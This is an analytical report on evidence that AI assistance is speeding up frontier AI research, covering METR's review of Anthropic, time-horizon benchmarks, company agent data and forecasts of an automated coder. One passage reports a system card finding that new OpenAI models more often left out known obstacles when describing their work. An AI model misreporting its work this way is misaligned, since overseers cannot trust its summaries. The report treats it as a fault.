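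One very good model can look like a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the new model, converts the gain in its index score into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Nobody tested the model on tasks that long, but the estimate gives an idea of how far Mythos Preview rose above the trend.

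One unusually large improvement may raise the scores of all a company's later models, even if progress then continues at the old rate. An analyst who fits a trend line that can bend but not jump would mistake that improvement for faster progress. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at public models can reasonably argue that this happened with Mythos.

The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because their scores continued to rise quickly after the jump. But according to dprkay, the chart also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. In that case, Anthropic has still sped up considerably, but by less than METR's central estimate.

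dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased entries have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart from them, equal to about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes these to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they provide less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests.

Epoch AI tests whether capabilities have accelerated by comparing the fit of a single straight line, a line with one bend, curves that steepen continuously, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It accepts a bend only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion.

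Predictions depend heavily on whether the trend bent once or is still steepening. After a single bend, progress continues at a new constant rate, while on a steepening curve it keeps accelerating, as it would if each generation of AI sped up work on the next. Analysts cannot reliably tell which is happening because they have only one year of data since October 2025, covering few models.

### What caused the acceleration?

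METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a clear acceleration. It explains that progress depends on growing compute and that research effort brings diminishing returns (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost by uncutnews of METR's discussion). A marked acceleration would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute should produce steady progress on the index, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR saw Anthropic's figures and found that growth had not sped up enough to do so. This is METR's firmest claim about causes, but the public has no compute figures to check it against.

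With training compute ruled out, the speed-up could still have come from Anthropic giving its researchers more chips for experiments or recruiting better people. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that an idea used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI assistance they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

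METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that AI's contribution grew over the year and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

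The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but the staff's productivity polls are weak evidence. People in a company that had grown quickly and changed its training methods might give similar answers even without that speedup. Better evidence would show which improvements AI made possible and how much each contributed to the final models. METR saw records attributing progress to particular staff, but its public report does not give AI's share for individual stages of training, so outsiders cannot work out how METR arrived at its estimate.

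In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the speedup in Anthropic's scores: Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Epoch's index of the best models from all developers began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A breakdown by company shows that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025.

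On this account, AI assistance may have contributed little to the speedup. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak. If AI had since doubled the pace at the frontier again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. But in Epoch's index, nostalgebraist sees each of the two companies doubling its pace only once, at different times.

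This seriously challenges METR's attribution, particularly because OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily. It fits METR's warning that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

The strongest reply is that the public index omits models the companies use internally. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. OpenAI may also have unreleased models that would show an acceleration. However, nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's bend in the public index, so that bend does not depend on internal models.

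Both explanations could be right about different parts of the year. Reasoning training may have caused most of the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have caused most of it later, as the easy gains from that training ran out. This would match METR's view that AI's share has grown. But if the slope has been roughly constant since the bend, one effect must have faded about as fast as the other grew, which would be something of a coincidence. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, as one reason its estimate might be too low.

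Revenue figures, which do not depend on benchmarks, are also ambiguous. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth can speed up because Anthropic makes up more of the total, even if neither company is growing faster than before.

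On the evidence so far, AI assistance is probably responsible for a substantial part of Anthropic's current pace, because researchers there describe a plausible mechanism and METR, which has seen the confidential data, thinks it accounts for most of the acceleration. The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that Anthropic's index scores are rising faster.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

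The size of AI's contribution has practical consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra calls this threshold "dramatic acceleration".

In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

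In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible.

METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

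Both of Anthropic's statements were compatible with its private estimate, but readers of the public one would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own analysts believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

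Cotra's view that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold depends partly on whether the threshold applies to the whole increase in pace or only to the part caused by AI. METR's central estimate for the whole increase is almost exactly at the threshold, while its best guesses give about 1.7 for the part caused by AI, which is below it. The uncertainty in both figures is far larger than the difference between them.

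A threshold of exactly two is therefore hard to use. The company can measure the pace of progress only after several models have come out, and must then estimate what the pace would have been without AI. If it waits until the estimate is clearly above two, it may already have been over the threshold for months. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is at least no more precise than the evidence allows.

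Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR's report the day it came out, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about.

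McCandlish is not independent, since he works at Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. But he has access to the redacted evidence, and he had some reason to dispute a report that accused his company of understating its progress. His agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data. It doesn't help in judging the 80% figure, because he gives no figure of his own.

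His argument for secrecy is stronger for technical details, such as which training methods improved most, than for summary figures. Anthropic could probably publish the growth rate of its compute relative to earlier years, or a range for AI's contribution at each stage of training, without teaching competitors much about its methods. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence without making it public.

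McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including how it compares with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the compute and staffing trends that METR could not publish, because outsiders could then test the rival explanations.

### Data from OpenAI and Google

A different measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time during pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same data and proposed using it to monitor the pace of development.

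A company can measure perplexity on a fixed body of text without deciding how much harder one task is than another, as a benchmark index requires. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. If AI assistance mainly improves reasoning training or the data used for it, a company's perplexity could improve at a steady rate while its models become more capable much faster. To compare results, companies would also have to use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

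In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark progress reflects what happens inside AI companies. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real work, he finds that the research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict.

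Naam's criticism also applies to METR's work at Anthropic, because AECI measures tasks with gradable answers. A company's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks but much less on the messy projects that make up most research. METR mentions this possibility, but also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The OpenAI trend he describes covers only four months, and there is no comparable record from before coding agents, so it cannot show whether AI has changed OpenAI's pace.

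## How much research can AI systems do on their own?

By late 2026, AI systems could do many well-defined research tasks of a few hours without help, but people still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. On METR's tests, the best models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. Forecasters disagree about which figure is the better guide to automated research.

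### Which parts of research can AI do?

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about how they spend their time and what AI might take over. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on writing and debugging code rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

The table lists their views alongside evidence from 2026. The percentages show how often OpenAI's agents completed a task without help. They come from the company's November report and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

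| Stage | How easy to automate, according to the 2024 interviews | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Hard, because it takes deep reasoning and new ideas | High-level planning was a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote |
| Designing experiments | Unclear, since researchers disagreed about how formulaic it is | Agents still struggled to plan experiments |
| Writing code | Easy for prototypes, unclear for large and efficient systems | 43% for research infrastructure, 25% for the code that runs finished models |
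| Debugging | Easy, partly because a fix is simple to check | Agents did much of the everyday troubleshooting but failed some hard cases |
| Running experiments | Easy for monitoring, unclear for organising large training runs | 79% for monitoring runs, 35% for launching them |
| Interpreting results | Hard, because the situations are new and mistakes are costly | 58% for analysis tasks |
| Deciding what comes next | Unclear for the next experiment, hard for a new direction | Models sometimes predicted better than experts which steps were worth taking |

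The interviewees were mostly right about which tasks would come first. The exception was analysis, which OpenAI's agents did better than building research infrastructure. This may be because the category is broad. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by a scheme from Epoch AI, in which analysis covers experiments, models, deployment and outside research. Tabulating the results of a training run and working out why a promising method failed would both count as analysis, but the first is much easier.

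Launching a training run is also very different from monitoring one. An agent that monitors a run reads logs and looks for familiar problems. To launch one, it has to get many settings right on a company's own cluster of chips. Owen's interviewees said these details rarely appear in models' training data.

OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues debug experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

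The amount of time AI saves is a poor guide to how close it is to doing research alone. The interviewees said that researchers spend relatively little time on high-level planning, but that a project's success depends on it. An AI system could do the work that fills most of a project's hours and still need a person to make the few decisions that matter most. Owen also mentions that researchers might keep doing tasks that AI could do because they need to know their own code closely.

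### METR's time horizons

The table gives METR's time horizons for successive models. Most of the values come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
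| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR described the Mythos Preview result as about the most it could measure without new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. With only five long tasks, one more success raises the measured success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

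In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a few weeks later its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Lee therefore thinks the apparent doubling between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which took only two months, could be a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. In Naam's edition of METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, and for a model with horizons of 16 and four hours the curve is simple:

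chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length in hours / 16)

This model would have a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task and a 99% chance of completing only tasks of about ten minutes. METR could not easily check the 99% figure, because doing so would require hundreds of varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

A model with an 80% chance of success at each four-hour step of a research project has only an 11% chance of getting through ten steps without an error. This assumes that the model never notices and fixes its own mistakes, which real agents sometimes do. A person who spends a few minutes checking each step could greatly improve the odds, so a system that does most of the work under supervision may still be far from doing it alone.

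METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

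That conclusion is too strong for AI research, much of which is software work of roughly this kind. OpenAI's agents also do worse on longer tasks and have improved over time, as one would expect from METR's results. Witkin's objections are better reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means the model can do whatever an employee does in two days.

### The tests of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published results on 20 November 2026 from a new METR task suite, which adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6, which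 Anthropic released in February. The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

The models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

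Designing an evaluation is close to real AI research, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. METR's standard was presumably demanding enough that some human proposals would fail it too. The philosophy test includes a human comparison but is less like the work of a laboratory. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist not involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks.

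### What the companies measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern does not choose its tasks, and it may ask for help. In the first seven months of that year, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

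The November report counts only unaided success, and it shows rapid improvement:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded, and its September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Some of the work judged successful may turn out to be flawed when checked more closely. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so agents often need close supervision.

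OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a member of the research staff worked. This measures how heavily researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve alone, since an agent that spends a night pursuing a bad idea adds as many hours as one that spends it solving a problem.

Anthropic publishes a figure closer to what this report calls autonomy. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. They say the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

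A model that rates research from written records could easily give AI too much credit. If two researchers choose an approach over lunch and Claude then spends a day carrying it out, the record will mostly show Claude's work. The increase since March is more reliable than the level, provided Anthropic used the same rater and standard throughout, because a rater that overrates AI's contribution now would have overrated it in March too. Independent researchers could test the figure by talking to the people involved in a random sample of the same projects and then rating those projects themselves.

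Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research work, while OpenAI's success rates are shares of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so the figures could easily describe similar laboratories. For example, if researchers gave agents half of their tasks and the agents completed 46% of those unaided, AI would do 23% of all the tasks by itself.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rated it High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the framework's 2025 version, High meant that a model helped about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did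 not reach High.

OpenAI ran five tests of this ability:

- find out why a failed research experiment went wrong, from its code and logs
- write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one
- shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget
- build a model that makes good predictions from competition data

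Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the third test a huge jump, though he notes that other scores fell. He thinks the tests alone don't give a full picture, but accepts them when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

All five tests give the model a goal, and most give it a number to improve. They are good evidence that Astra can do the middle stages of research, from writing code to fixing it, but almost no evidence about whether it can choose research questions. The rating therefore fits METR's finding that models do well on work that can be checked and poorly on work that requires judgement.

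The card also reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This is a serious fault for a laboratory that wants to supervise less, because a researcher who cannot trust an agent's summary has to inspect the work itself, and longer tasks produce more work to inspect.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do on real work. From Google's and OpenAI's data, he estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons inferred from benchmarks are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also takes the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon since June as a sign that the gap is widening.

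Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale could count as half an hour inside OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam considers this difference too small to explain his result, but it could explain most of it.

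His benchmark horizons are also estimates. METR had not measured the newest models on its older suite, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, using a rule that five points double the 80% horizon. If the rule fails for the strongest models, or a model's index score is five points too high, the gap he reports would be twice its true size.

METR's data are limited to tasks that a program can score, while OpenAI's cover whatever tasks researchers chose to give to agents. Those choices change as the agents get better, and OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. If October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. But researchers presumably don't delegate the tasks they least trust agents to do, so the success rate across all research tasks would be lower than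 the reported rate.

Messiness lowers the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. These failures would cut a model's 50% horizon from 16 hours to about 11 hours, and its 80% horizon from four hours to about one hour. If they reached 20%, the model would have no 80% horizon, however good it was at long tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

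OpenAI's own success rates provide a rough check on the trend. The estimates below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two groups of tasks, treating them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a doubling scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

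The horizon at 80% success hardly changed in seven months, which supports Naam. In the same data, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The results probably differ because agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing a fair number of short ones, as they would if ambiguity and faulty tools caused many of the failures.

These estimates are crude, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% values are much shorter than the shortest task in the data. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But the estimates do show that the claim that "AI is improving slowly at real research" depends on the success rate one chooses.

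Which success rate matters depends on how the agent is used. A researcher who checks every result may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, because a failure wastes only the run and the time spent looking at it. A laboratory that wants agents to work unsupervised for weeks needs them to be reliable on short steps, and Naam's evidence about that is worrying for anyone who expects full automation soon. Ambiguous requests are a normal part of a job, and a good human researcher would ask what they meant or work it out.

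Naam is right that the companies' data are a better guide than benchmarks to what AI does on its own today. His claim about the rate of change is weaker, because OpenAI's trend is short and Google has published data for only one period, which can't confirm it.

### Research projects run by AI

A few experiments have given AI systems whole research projects to carry out. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept more tentative work than the main conference. In a separate study, AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. That result is more impressive, though it doesn't show that AI systems can find problems worth solving.

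Some of Owen's interviewees suggested that open-ended performance improvement might remain a bottleneck after AI mastered easier tasks. METR tested one case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further progress by people and by AI.

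METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to work out that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

METR summarizes its results with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people deliver the same improvement. On smaller budgets, AI delivers more. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which is a little under three days' pay for a person. Beyond that, people kept finding improvements, while the best model largely stopped. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The models it tested are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better than its predecessors on OpenAI's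 test of the same kind.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project but that many were not very original, though he praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

### Is research taste a separate barrier?

The case for a separate barrier starts with how companies train models. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. This method requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If it takes a year to learn whether a direction was good, a model gets very little feedback, and other things will have changed by the time it arrives.

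People who expect AI systems' research taste to improve along with their other abilities argue that much of taste is prediction. A researcher with good taste can correctly guess which of two proposed experiments will work. Every finished experiment shows whether such a guess was right, and frontier AI companies have records of many. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that models can already make these predictions better than experts in some situations. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, partly because the companies have unmatched data on their own methods.

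It is easier to train a model to predict which idea will work than to think of the idea. The NanoGPT results suggest that models can produce many workable ideas but few surprising ones. METR's evaluation-design test suggests that they also have trouble deciding what is worth finding out. There is no obvious way to grade either ability. A company could ask its best researchers to grade proposals and train a model on the grades, but the model would learn those researchers' opinions, so its judgment might be no better than theirs.

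A model can make up for some lack of research taste by trying many ideas. People's taste is also far from perfect, and the speedrun's contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If each trial takes two minutes, a model that tries 50 mediocre ideas may do as well as a person who tries five good ones. But when a trial takes a week on thousands of chips, the model runs out of compute long before it has tried 50. Taste therefore matters most for large experiments, which also provide the fewest examples to learn from.

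The evidence suggests that models' research taste is more likely to lag behind their other skills than to hit a separate barrier. Models already show some taste where feedback comes within hours or days, and they are becoming able to do longer tasks. Nobody yet knows how quickly they are improving at vaguer judgements that take longer to check, because METR's tests of these are new. The case for a separate barrier will look much weaker if METR repeats its evaluation-design test on the models of 2027 and its staff start using some of the designs, and much stronger if the designs are still useless once time horizons have grown to months.

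## How do forecasters arrive at a date for automated AI research?

Most forecasters extend a trend. They choose a milestone and a measure that should rise as AI approaches it, estimate how fast that measure is growing, decide what level would count as reaching the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. More elaborate models also allow for AI speeding up its own development, which brings the date forward. Forecasters can take growth rates partly from data, but they mostly have to guess the required level. Reasonable choices can put the date anywhere from 2027 to the mid-2030s.

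### From a milestone to a date

The AI Futures Project's model is the most complete public example of a forecasting model for automated AI research. Its main milestone is the automated coder, defined as AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The original version, from December 2025, used METR's time horizons at 80% success as a measurable proxy for progress toward that milestone.

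A rough calculation needs only three numbers. In early 2026 the leading model had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months and that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Getting from 1 hour 10 minutes to 2,000 hours takes nearly 11 doublings, or about 43 months, which gives a date in the autumn of 2029.

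The AI Futures Project adds several factors to this calculation. Growth in compute and staff may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or investment, which would delay the milestone. AI's help with research would bring it forward. The group also expects each doubling to take less time than the last, even without that help, because it thinks the horizon must eventually become infinite.

The model treats AI's help with research as a feedback loop. At each step, it estimates how much of the coding AI can do and how much faster this lets the company set up experiments. Limited compute for experiments reduces the benefit. The remaining speedup leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so the amount of coding AI can do at the next step. Once AI does all the coding, further progress depends mainly on its research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. When its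 taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company has a superhuman AI researcher.

The forecasters are unsure of most of the inputs, so they give each one a range of plausible values and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median date is the one by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The Project says that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

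### Time horizon, coding speed-up and revenue

The main weakness of using the time horizon as a stand-in is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it might have to be a hundred years. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach those two horizons almost three and a half years apart. The shape of the trend matters even more. When he replaced the steepening curve with a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the plain exponential gave 2030.

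He also worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the final acceleration that his theory predicts.

In August 2026 the team added two more stand-ins. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give the most weight to coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers at coding. They think there is much less uncertainty about which coding speed-up corresponds to an automated coder than about which time horizon does, and that a date based on coding speed-up depends less on whether the trend steepens.

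Coding speed-up is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2 for August. He took 1.04, the result for the new developers in METR's late-2025 trial, as a rough lower bound, and also considered the factor of 4 that Anthropic's research staff had reported in the spring. He gave some weight to Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made all research labour, including work other than coding, 1.7 times as productive.

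The growth rate is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys gave a speed-up of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview. The company began using Mythos Preview internally about five months after the earlier model and released it about seven months after. The gain over working without AI therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

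This result depends heavily on the early survey. The early figure is the median answer from heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is an average over a broader group of research staff. If the true speed-up in September 2025 was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain rose only sixfold, and the uncorrected doubling time becomes 2.7 months. The team replies that exaggeration by staff would explain the trend only if it had grown considerably over time.

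Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an automated coder.

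Revenue is only loosely connected to that event. A company's sales can rise because it moves chips from research to serving customers or raises its prices. It could also earn an enormous amount from AI that helps engineers but cannot replace them. In December the Project had tried an even simpler version, which extended the revenue of frontier AI companies from $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But the Project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

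All three stand-in methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The same three people chose the settings for every method, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple speed-up model before he chose his settings for the full one. The methods also use the same compute projections, so an error there would affect all of them.

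### A worked example

The simple speed-up model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because engineers with no AI have a speed-up of 1 and a gain of zero. If the speed-up is now *u*, the target is *U* and the gain doubles every *T* months, the time to reach the target is

months = *T* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Suppose the speed-up is 2, the target is 10 and the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 9, which takes about 3.2 doublings, or 16 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the speed-up reaches 10 in December 2027.

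Kokotajlo thought a tenfold speed-up would not be enough for an automated coder and put the target at 20. The full model gives 32 in its median case. The table shows how the date changes with the target and the doubling time, starting from a speed-up of 2 in August 2026.

| Doubling time of the gain | Target of 10 | Target of 20 | Target of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
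| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 8 months | September 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |

Kokotajlo's own settings give a date of May 2028. Raising his target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because exponential growth covers that difference quickly. Lengthening the doubling time from five to eight months adds over a year.

The dates depend strongly on the starting speed-up. If the true speed-up in August was 1.2, the gain was 0.2 and needed 2.3 doublings to reach Kokotajlo's starting point, which delays every date in the middle row by almost a year. With a speed-up of 1.04, the delay is nearly two years. If Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold speed-up, the dates in that row come eight months earlier.

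These dates are for coding only. A superhuman AI researcher would also need research taste.

### How the team's dates have moved

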